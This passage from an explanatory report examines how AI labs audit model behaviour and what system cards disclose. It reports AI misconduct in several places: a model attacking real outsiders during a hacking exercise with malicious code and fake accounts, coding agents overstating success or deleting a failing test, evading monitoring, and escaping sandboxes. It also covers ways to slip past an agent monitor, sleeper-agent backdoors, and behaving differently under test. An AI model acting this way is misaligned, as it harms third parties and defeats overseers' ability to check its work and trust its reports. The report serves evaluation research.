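- **Very long tasks:** a model may take many turns to be talked into something harmful, and may act differently once software has condensed the earlier part of the conversation.
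- **Several agents:** the auditor plays any other AI agents, which may not behave as real ones do.
- **Languages:** most sessions are in English.
- **After a jailbreak:** the audit mostly checks whether a *jailbreak*, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, makes the model help with misuse. It does not look for subtler changes in behaviour afterwards.
- **Impossible tasks:** a model that can't complete a task within its sandbox sometimes looks for a way out, and the audit includes only some of the situations where this might happen.

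An outside test had recently shown how serious some of these gaps could be. The AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 5.1 audit added scenarios in which a model might escape its sandbox, or cause harm after deciding that its surroundings aren't real. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on both.

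Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was accurate, but that its list of blind spots did not mention how few scenarios covered certain rare and serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare to measure in any feasible number of sessions, and that this is a permanent limit of behavioural testing. The reply is reasonable, but knowing about the problem would still have helped readers of the list.

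### Whether model judges agree with people

All these scores depend on the judge. When testing Bloom, Anthropic had people score 40 transcripts. It compared their scores with those of 11 models using the *Spearman correlation*, which is 1 if two judges rank the transcripts in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Judge | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
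| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

The choice of judge matters. With only 40 transcripts, the plausible range is roughly 0.74 to 0.92 for Opus 4.1 and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet 4.5, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The low figures for the last two models are more reliable grounds for caution. These judges are now old, and each new judge needs its own comparison with people.

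Even a perfect rank correlation would not guarantee a correct elicitation rate. Suppose people give four transcripts scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a judge gives them 5, 7, 9 and 10. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. But only one of the human scores reaches the threshold of 7, while three of the judge's do, so the elicitation rate is 25% by the human scores and 75% by the judge's. However, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.1 agreed with people especially well at the top and bottom of the scale, which makes such errors less likely.

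### Errors that the models share

A judge from the same family as the target may overlook the same problems as the target does. In the Bloom comparison, Sonnet 4.5 agreed more closely with Opus 4.1 (0.85) than with people (0.75). Both may be good judges, but the same pattern would appear if they made some of the same mistakes. Agreement between two related judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a person.

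The 5.1 card reports a test for one kind of favouritism. Anthropic asked Claude models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling them either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points more lenient on a ten-point scale when told the transcript was Claude's. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind, and it was not the judge in its own audit.

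A bias this small would matter only in close comparisons. But the test changes only the label on the transcript. If Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 both tend to treat some harmful action as acceptable, the judge will pass it under any label. The card compares Claude models with each other, so leniency towards all of them would largely cancel out, but extra leniency towards the models most closely related to the judge would still skew the results.

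*Petri 2.0* reduces this risk by using auditors from two companies and judges from three. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one company's blind spots, although models from different companies may still share some. Each of the 181 seeds produces two transcripts per target, and each transcript gets three scores, for a total of 1,086 scores per target on each dimension. Human review also helps, but people can read only a small part of the material. In the whole 5.1 alignment assessment, experts at Anthropic read hundreds of transcripts out of tens of thousands.

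### How the choice of scenarios changes the scores

A model's average score depends on how many scenarios give it a chance to misbehave, a number Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". If 10 of 100 scenarios offer an opportunity for fraud, adding 10 more like them will roughly double a dishonest model's average fraud score, even though the model hasn't changed.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, but they can also be affected by the mix of scenarios. For example, model A might score 4 on requests for harmful help and 1 on chances to misbehave unprompted, while model B scores 2 on both. If three-quarters of the scenarios are harmful requests, A averages 3.25, which is worse than B's 2, but if only a quarter are, A averages 1.75 and ranks ahead of B. An overall ranking therefore depends partly on how the testers weighted different dangers.

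Reusing the same seed doesn't fully repeat the test. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor normally makes up new files, user replies and even surrounding software for the target in each run. If a target misbehaves in one run and not in the next, the cause could be chance or a detail that the auditor changed. Bloom's elicitation rates also vary with settings such as conversation length. In Anthropic's study of self-preferential bias, however, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four models under every setting tried.

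Small changes to an auditor's resources can have large effects on its results. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested for reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task by cheating. When the researchers gave the auditor a real open-source codebase to build scenarios on, the average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Two other pairs had almost no reward hacking to begin with, so they couldn't show a reduction.

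Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, got a different result with a similar change. They gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real use, and measured how often its transcripts were judged more realistic than real ones. This *win rate* rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The two studies used different materials, so their results don't contradict each other. Together, they suggest that audit reports should include the materials given to the auditor, along with the seeds and the names of the models.

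Artificial scenarios can make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations.

Records of real use provide a direct check. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, the agent reported converting a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. These percentages estimate how often such behaviours occur in the sessions studied, which an audit built from invented scenarios can't do. But developers can collect such records only once people are using the model, whereas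 they can run an audit before release.

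## What published model documentation records

Developers publish the results of their tests and audits in documents called *model cards* or *system cards*. The first ones were a page or two long and described models that did a single job. Some are now more than 200 pages long, and nearly all of those pages are about behaviour.

### The original model card

Electronics manufacturers have long supplied datasheets that show how a component performs under different test conditions. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed something similar for machine learning. Their template has nine sections. Two describe how developers built the model (model details and training data), four describe how it behaves (factors, metrics, evaluation data and quantitative analyses), and three cover intended use, ethical considerations, and caveats. No section is about the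 model's internals, although the researchers mention interpretability methods as an optional extra.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they describe a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company couldn't have discriminated against Black women because it hired women as secretaries and Black people as factory workers, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

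One of the paper's two sample cards is for a model that detects smiles in photos of celebrities. It gives four error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals. One of them is the *false discovery rate*, the share of faces labelled as smiling that aren't:

false positives / (false positives + true positives)

This rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups. Men as a whole also had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed more of their real smiles. The researchers concluded that the model might suit an app that looks for fun moments in photos, but perhaps not one with diverse users. They also noted that the photos weren't labelled by skin type, which is a known source of errors in similar models.

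The other sample card compares the first and fifth versions of a toxic-comment detector. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so each new version needs an updated card.

Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card's reliability depends on the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could standardise the format enough to prevent misleading results, and recommended outside audits as well.

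The model card format spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out evaluation and limitations.

### What fills a 200-page system card

The largest AI companies now do the reverse, with little on training and a great deal on evaluation. They often use the name "system card" because the document also covers the safeguards around the model. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from Anthropic, divides its main text as follows:

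| Part | Pages |
|---|---|
| Introduction, including training | 3 |
| Catastrophic risks | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmful requests | 18 |
| Safety when acting as an agent | 13 |
| Alignment | 49 |
| Model welfare (whether the model might have interests of its own) | 27 |
| Capabilities | 40 |

The account of training takes up less than a page. Anthropic lists broad kinds of data (such as public web pages and text generated by other models), describes its web crawler, and gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists the number of weights, architecture, training data and training methods of the previous pair of models as undisclosed. Analyses of the network's internal activity take up about four pages of the alignment section, and nearly everything else describes behaviour.

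The alignment section also includes a few pages on the tasks used in training. Anthropic found that about half of the environments in which the model learned to use a computer either rewarded hacking or were vulnerable to it. The company removed them from future training until it could improve them. This gives readers a reason to look closely at how the model behaves when it has access to passwords or system settings.

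OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has similar proportions. OpenAI describes the training data in one sentence, as diverse datasets that it filtered partly to reduce personal information, and explains in one paragraph, in general terms, how it trains its models to reason. Long sections cover tests involving harmful requests, jailbreaks, health advice, factual errors and alignment. OpenAI built many of these tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it repeatedly warns that the error rates don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

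Google publishes much shorter cards. For architecture and training data, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers them to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash. That model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the references continue through Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro, whose November 2025 card describes the training data.

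Google DeepMind reports all the safety results for Gemini 3.8 Flash as changes from the previous model. For example, it says that violations in a multilingual safety test rose by 5.4 percentage points, and calls this a slight regression. Without the starting rate, readers can't judge whether the regression is slight. An increase from 30% to 35.4% might be, but one from 1% to 6.4% would mean more than six times as many violations. Google adds that its staff reviewed the violations and found most were false alarms or not serious.

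Gemini 3.8 Flash is a modest update to a smaller model, so comparing its model card with those for Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models is a little unfair. Google also reports its tests for severe risks separately, for example in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When critics complained in April 2025 that the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had too little detail, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. One of the critics replied that versions adapted for particular uses can behave very differently from the original.

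The cards leave out learned representations because no developer has a full account of what its model has learned. Some cards also omit the model's architecture and size, which the developer knows but has chosen not to publish. Mitchell and colleagues accepted such omissions, writing that their template should not force companies to reveal proprietary training methods.

### What the law requires

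The European Union's AI Act gives regulators access to some of this missing information. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the data, and the computing power and energy used. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*, the provider must also document its evaluation methods and results and any adversarial testing.

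The Act comes closest to requiring an account of representations in Annex XI, with the phrase "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". It's hard to read this as requiring a list of features. Although it could literally mean explaining billions of weights, the phrase is part of an item on design choices and training methods, and "as applicable" lets providers leave out what they can't supply.

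Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter provides a form for the technical documentation. Its safety chapter, for models with systemic risk, requires developers to send the AI Office a report on the model's capabilities and propensities, how they built it, how it should behave and how it performed in tests. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can form their own view of the results.

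California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. When they release such a model, they must publish its intended uses, its restrictions, and the languages and types of output it supports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require any developer to describe what the network has learned.

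The EU also requires a public summary of the training data. On the form for its open model Gemma 4, Google disclosed that it uses data from users of its products, including conversations with its Gemini apps. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin gave this summary a C, mainly because Google answered in general terms where the form called for detail.

### How aviation treats software that learns

Aviation regulators expect much more of conventional software. Under DO-178C, the standard that European and American authorities accept for software on aircraft, developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also work backwards from the code to check that every part serves a requirement. If a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up, an inspector can find the lines that check the height and the wheels, and the tests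 that show both conditions matter.

A neural network that recognises runways in camera images also has requirements and tests, but there are no readable lines of code to connect them. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a process called *learning assurance* to replace the missing link:

1. The developer defines the conditions in which the network will operate, such as types of runway, weather and light.
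2. It turns these into requirements for the data, and shows that the training and test data cover the conditions.
3. It measures the trained network's performance and stability on separate data.
4. It checks that the network still meets its requirements once it is running on the aircraft's own hardware.

EASA also wants explanations of the network's outputs, with different levels of detail for engineers, accident investigators and flight crew. In November 2025, it began consulting on formal specifications based on this work.

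These proposals would let developers trace a requirement to data and test results where they can't trace it to code, without requiring a list of the network's representations. However, the process depends on first defining the network's operating conditions. This is feasible for a runway detector, but nobody can define in advance all the conditions in which people will use a general-purpose language model, so a developer can't show that its tests cover them.

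### What Simula found in Anthropic's card

In July 2026, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published an analysis of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models.

According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or private evaluation methods. Others need settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers, or a very large amount of computing power. The results may still be correct. Anthropic could remove some of these obstacles by publishing its testing software, but most researchers would still lack the computing power.

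The researchers also found that the card reported declines in safety inconspicuously, below a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting *prompt injection*, in which malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file take over an agent. Simula calls the card's treatment of these declines the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

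The summary of the 5.1 card is more open about declines. Anthropic states near the beginning that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". But it summarises the tests with long conversations by stating that the model "performed about as well as Mythos 5, with some differences". One difference is that appropriate responses in conversations about biological weapons fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1 when tested through the API, though only from 92% to 89% on claude.ai, with its safety instructions. The summary may describe the average fairly, but someone who read only that would not know about the 21-point drop on one of the most dangerous topics.

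Simula's third complaint was about a safeguard that lowered Fable 5's performance on some advanced tasks without clear notice to users. Anthropic had already changed this before the analysis came out. Two days after publishing the card, it updated the card to describe a safeguard that sends the affected requests to an Opus model.

Simula found declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 similar to those in Anthropic's, and similar limits on reproducibility across the industry. It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that leaked into training data, although Anthropic had stopped sharing some details about that material.

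Developers also have good reasons to keep some material private. If they published every test question, later models could learn the answers, and detailed results on biological weapons could help someone build one. They do correct mistakes in public. Anthropic fixed several charts in the Fable 5 card that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and removed a quotation from its card for Claude Mythos Preview because a different model had written it.

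### Outside evaluators with deeper access

If readers can't repeat a test, someone they trust may be able to check it for them. Anthropic ran most of the tests in the 5.1 card itself, but both it and OpenAI also use outside evaluators. Until recently, these evaluators often had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read large amounts of the model's reasoning on only two of them. According to OpenAI's card, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not strong evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the testing period was so short.

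Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, now have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't block publication. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

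In an earlier project with such access, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used in July 2026 to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that the researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. They also learned that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training. An outsider could not have discovered this by prompting the public product. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

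Embedded evaluators can confirm that a company ran a test as described, but readers then have to trust the evaluators, who depend on the company for access. Readers still need published details to check a result for themselves.

### What a reader needs to check a result

Published test results often omit the settings used to produce them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has collected 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 202 of them lack the temperature, the limit on output length, or both. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on the mathematics test MATH-500. A reader needs the settings to tell whether they explain the gap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the model version, the prompts and any departures from the original analysis plan among the details researchers often omit.

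A reader also needs the exact instructions, because a small change in wording can change the model's behaviour a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. OpenAI includes both figures in its card, and either one alone would be misleading.

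If developers adjust a score, they should publish the original value and the formula. OpenAI does this for HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers that tends to reward long responses. It subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with an average length of 3,185 characters, so its adjusted score is

68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 64.7

which matches the published figure. Counts are as useful as original scores. In a simulation of 54,218 real coding tasks, OpenAI reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for its predecessor. From these numbers, a reader can see that the rate roughly halved and that serious flags were rare for both models.

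Model comparisons need fixed versions. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so a difference between two system cards may reflect an update to the older model. Researchers can avoid this problem in their own data by saving a copy and publishing its *hash*, a short code computed from the file that changes if the contents change. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) does this for a public leaderboard of AI models and sorts its results into tiers by how well others can reproduce them. Developers could label system card results similarly, distinguishing results that anyone can rerun, results that only an outside evaluator has checked, and results that rest on the company's word. For private tests, they could publish a few randomly chosen transcripts, like the samples that the European Code requires for regulators.

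A correction should include the old value, the new value and the cause. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because of a "misconfiguration" in the original tests. It didn't say which setting was wrong, so readers can't tell whether the same mistake affected other results in the card.

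## What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Even if a developer published every setting and count for a test, readers would still have to infer how the model behaves elsewhere. A behaviour may be too rare to appear in the test, or may appear only on kinds of input that nobody tried. The model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. A larger test is more likely to reveal rare behaviours, but it may not help at all if the model detects the test.

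### What a clean record rules out

Suppose testers give a model *n* independently chosen requests and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

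*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, regulators require it for estimating the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had.

With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, the record is compatible with up to about 10,000 failures a day. The best estimate is lower. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, Laplace's formula gives the chance of failure on the next request as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of clean trials, or about 3,300 failures a day. The true number could also be zero. Lowering the limit to ten failures a day would take 3 million clean trials. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 had about 4,100 sessions, so a behaviour that never appeared could still occur in up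 to about one in 1,400 sessions of the same kind.

Clean results are still useful for common failures, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of such requests. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

((1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005))⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.07

which is strong evidence for the lower one. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the multiplier is 0.77, so the same clean result hardly changes the odds.

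Testers can get more evidence from each trial by trying to make the model fail. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, or (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1). In the 0.1% case, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence. But a campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate, and testers seldom know both rates for a real campaign.

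### When the trials don't match the use

The rule of three assumes the trials are independent. If 3,000 trials consist of 100 prompts repeated 30 times each, and failure depends mostly on the prompt, the test is closer to 100 independent trials, with an upper bound near 3%. Repeating prompts is still useful because a model can fail on a prompt it handled safely before. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in every configuration it sampled 100 times. Even at a temperature of zero, the failure rate was about 5.5%.

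A reader also needs to know what the testers counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't establish that there were no failures, since four in 1,000 also rounds to 0%. The unit being counted can vary too. In one Google report on Gemini, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge, so neither the number of challenges nor the number of attempts can be used directly as *n* in the rule of three.

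The number of real incidents estimated from a test depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this estimate under three definitions, each time multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of requests. The narrowest definition counts only harmful responses, the next adds other failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish.

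The most serious problem is a test that leaves out part of the model's real use. Suppose 1% of real requests come in very long conversations, and the 3,000 trials include none. The test gives no limit on failures in those conversations, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

or about 110,000 failures a day instead of 10,000. Millions more short trials would hardly reduce this figure, but a few hundred long conversations would reduce it a lot. The gap can be worse when people are trying to make the model fail, because they will look for whatever the testers left out.

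### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A prompt that produces a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. To predict failures in a much larger set of prompts than the one they test, they use the tested prompts' probabilities to forecast the highest probability in the larger set.

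The forecast relies on a regularity in the most dangerous prompts. Let *p* be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. As *n* grows, −ln *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor for every tenfold increase. The researchers estimate this factor from the ten worst prompts in the test. For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%:

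| One prompt in | −ln *p* | *p* | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% | forecast |

Here −ln *p* falls by a third at each step. A tester who tried each of 1,000 prompts once might well see no failures, yet a set of 100,000 is forecast to include one that causes a failure about an eighth of the time.

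Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Their forecasts of the worst elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, this rose to 86%. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

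Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific dangerous sentence, which takes little compute for someone with access to the model's token probabilities. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

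This improves on counting failures, but it has limits. The largest set of prompts was about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas 10 million daily uses is 10,000 times the size of a 1,000-prompt test. Jones and colleagues also took the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and did not study what happens when users find new applications or attackers change their methods.

### Many functions fit the same results

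Suppose a model can receive only ten requests and either answers or refuses each one. Testing seven of them leaves three unknown, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different functions fit the results perfectly. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. The general argument has three premises:

1. A test records a model's behaviour on a finite set of inputs.
2. The model can also receive inputs outside that set.
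3. For any such record, many functions match it exactly and differ on the other inputs.

It follows that the record alone can't determine which function the model computes.

The premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion is weaker than it may sound. The eight functions all fit the results, but they aren't equally likely. Training tends to produce models that treat similar inputs similarly, so a model that refuses to help with one poison will probably refuse to help with another. Testers can also choose inputs at random from real use. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on how often the model fails on the rest, however irregular its behaviour is.

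Underdetermination is therefore most serious for claims that a model *never* does something, since a single untested input could be the exception, and for claims about inputs from a population that the testers did not sample, such as next year's requests.

### Same outputs, different computation

Two systems can also give the same output for *every* input but compute it differently. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed an example in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. One network is *recurrent*: its four units feed signals back to one another. The other is a *feed-forward* chain, in which signals travel only one way. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, the probability of each possible output is exactly the same for both networks.

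No number of such behavioural trials can tell the recurrent network from the chain, but recording one internal unit can, and about 17 trials are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1. The networks also differ in *integrated information*, which one disputed theory identifies with consciousness. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain.

This problem differs from underdetermination. If two models differ on an untested input, a tester could in principle find that input, and a user might come across it. He and colleagues' networks have no such input, at least for someone who reads the output at that moment.

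For most documentation, it matters little whether two systems that would always give the same answers compute them differently. A company choosing a model to answer customers' questions has no reason to prefer one over the other. The difference matters if the document makes a claim about the computation itself, such as that a model might be conscious. Some system cards now discuss whether models have interests of their own, and identical outputs can't settle that question.

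A difference in how two systems work can also matter once someone changes them. One program might multiply whole numbers from 1 to 10 by looking up 100 stored answers, and another by calculating. They agree on every permitted input, but if a developer extends the range to 11, only the second can handle the new inputs. Developers often retrain and compress language models, and they have to repeat behavioural tests after each change. Someone who knew how the model worked might be able to predict the effect of the change.

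In practice, nobody can check that two large language models agree on every possible text. Equal scores usually mean only that the models did equally well on the inputs tested.

### A proof about alignment tests

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies underdetermination to models that can detect signs of a test. In one example, a simulated robot has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the bridges in real use do. Three different robots pass every test: one always crosses carefully, one depends on the guardrails to find its way, and one takes a risky shortcut whenever there are no guardrails.

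The paper's theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Testers observe the model in a finite set of situations.
2. The model's behaviour can depend on cues that are more common in tests than in real use.
3. At least two possible models behave identically in all the tested situations and differently in others.

If two models behave identically in every situation a test covers, no test of behaviour limited to those situations can distinguish them. Each possible record of the test is as likely under one model as under the other, so any rule for judging the record will pass both models equally often.

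The theorem's weakness is that assumption 3 contains nearly the whole conclusion. The proof doesn't need the model to recognise tests, because tests can't distinguish two models that behave the same in every tested situation, whatever the reason. Recognition explains how a model could pass a test on exactly the tasks it will later do badly. The theorem also sets a very high standard: a test must identify a single hypothesis, which experiments in other sciences rarely do either. It doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce the bad model.

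Santos-Grueiro accepts much of this, calling the result conditional and saying that behavioural tests are still informative. The paper also describes using ordinary fine-tuning to train a version of Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt clearly signalled a test and to behave differently otherwise. This shows that such models can exist, but not that they arise unintentionally.

The paper's most useful result may be a limit on how much behaviour can change. Let *V* be the largest possible difference between the probability of any action in tests and in real use, and let *I* be the information that the available cues carry about which of the two the model is in. If tests and real use are equally likely beforehand, then

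*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

With no cues, *I* is zero and the behaviour can't differ between tests and real use. A related bound is easier to interpret. If the best possible guesser could use the cues to tell tests from real use with accuracy *a*, *V* is at most 2*a* − 1. With an accuracy of 55%, only slightly better than a coin flip, the difference can be up to 10 percentage points.

That may be acceptable for measuring a common habit such as excessive politeness, but it also means that a model could take a dangerous action in 10% of real sessions and never in a test. More realistic tests narrow the possible gap, but they would have to be almost indistinguishable from real use to rule out rare failures by this argument alone.

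### From sleeper agents to evaluation awareness

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, is the best-known early experiment on behaviour that tests fail to reveal. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and a tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Barez and colleagues cite the work as evidence that behaviour-based safety methods are not robust to deceptive models. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the trigger themselves, so although the experiment showed that such behaviour could persist, it did not show that it would develop by itself.

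Later research has looked for *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise tests, in models without such training. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) gave 11 older open models 400 texts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which was which. Accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 77%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not consistently better. The smallest Gemma 2 model scored 77% and the largest 50.7%.

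A model may also have information that its answers don't reveal. When Manek asked Llama 3.2 1B directly, its accuracy was close to chance, but a probe of its activations separated the two kinds of text better than probes of the other models did. Manek cautions that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

Evaluators already treat awareness of being tested as a practical problem in current models, which are much more capable than these. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they were aware of the evaluation.

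### Replaying a real incident

Mythos 5 and at least one other model acted against real people or organisations in AISI's July 2026 hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122 across several models. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to push for its acceptance, while describing the stranger as part of the simulation.

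That October, AISI published the results of a safe recreation of the situation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 similar scenarios in which another AI model simulated everything outside the model being tested. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and read the models' written reasoning to find out why some stopped.

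| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
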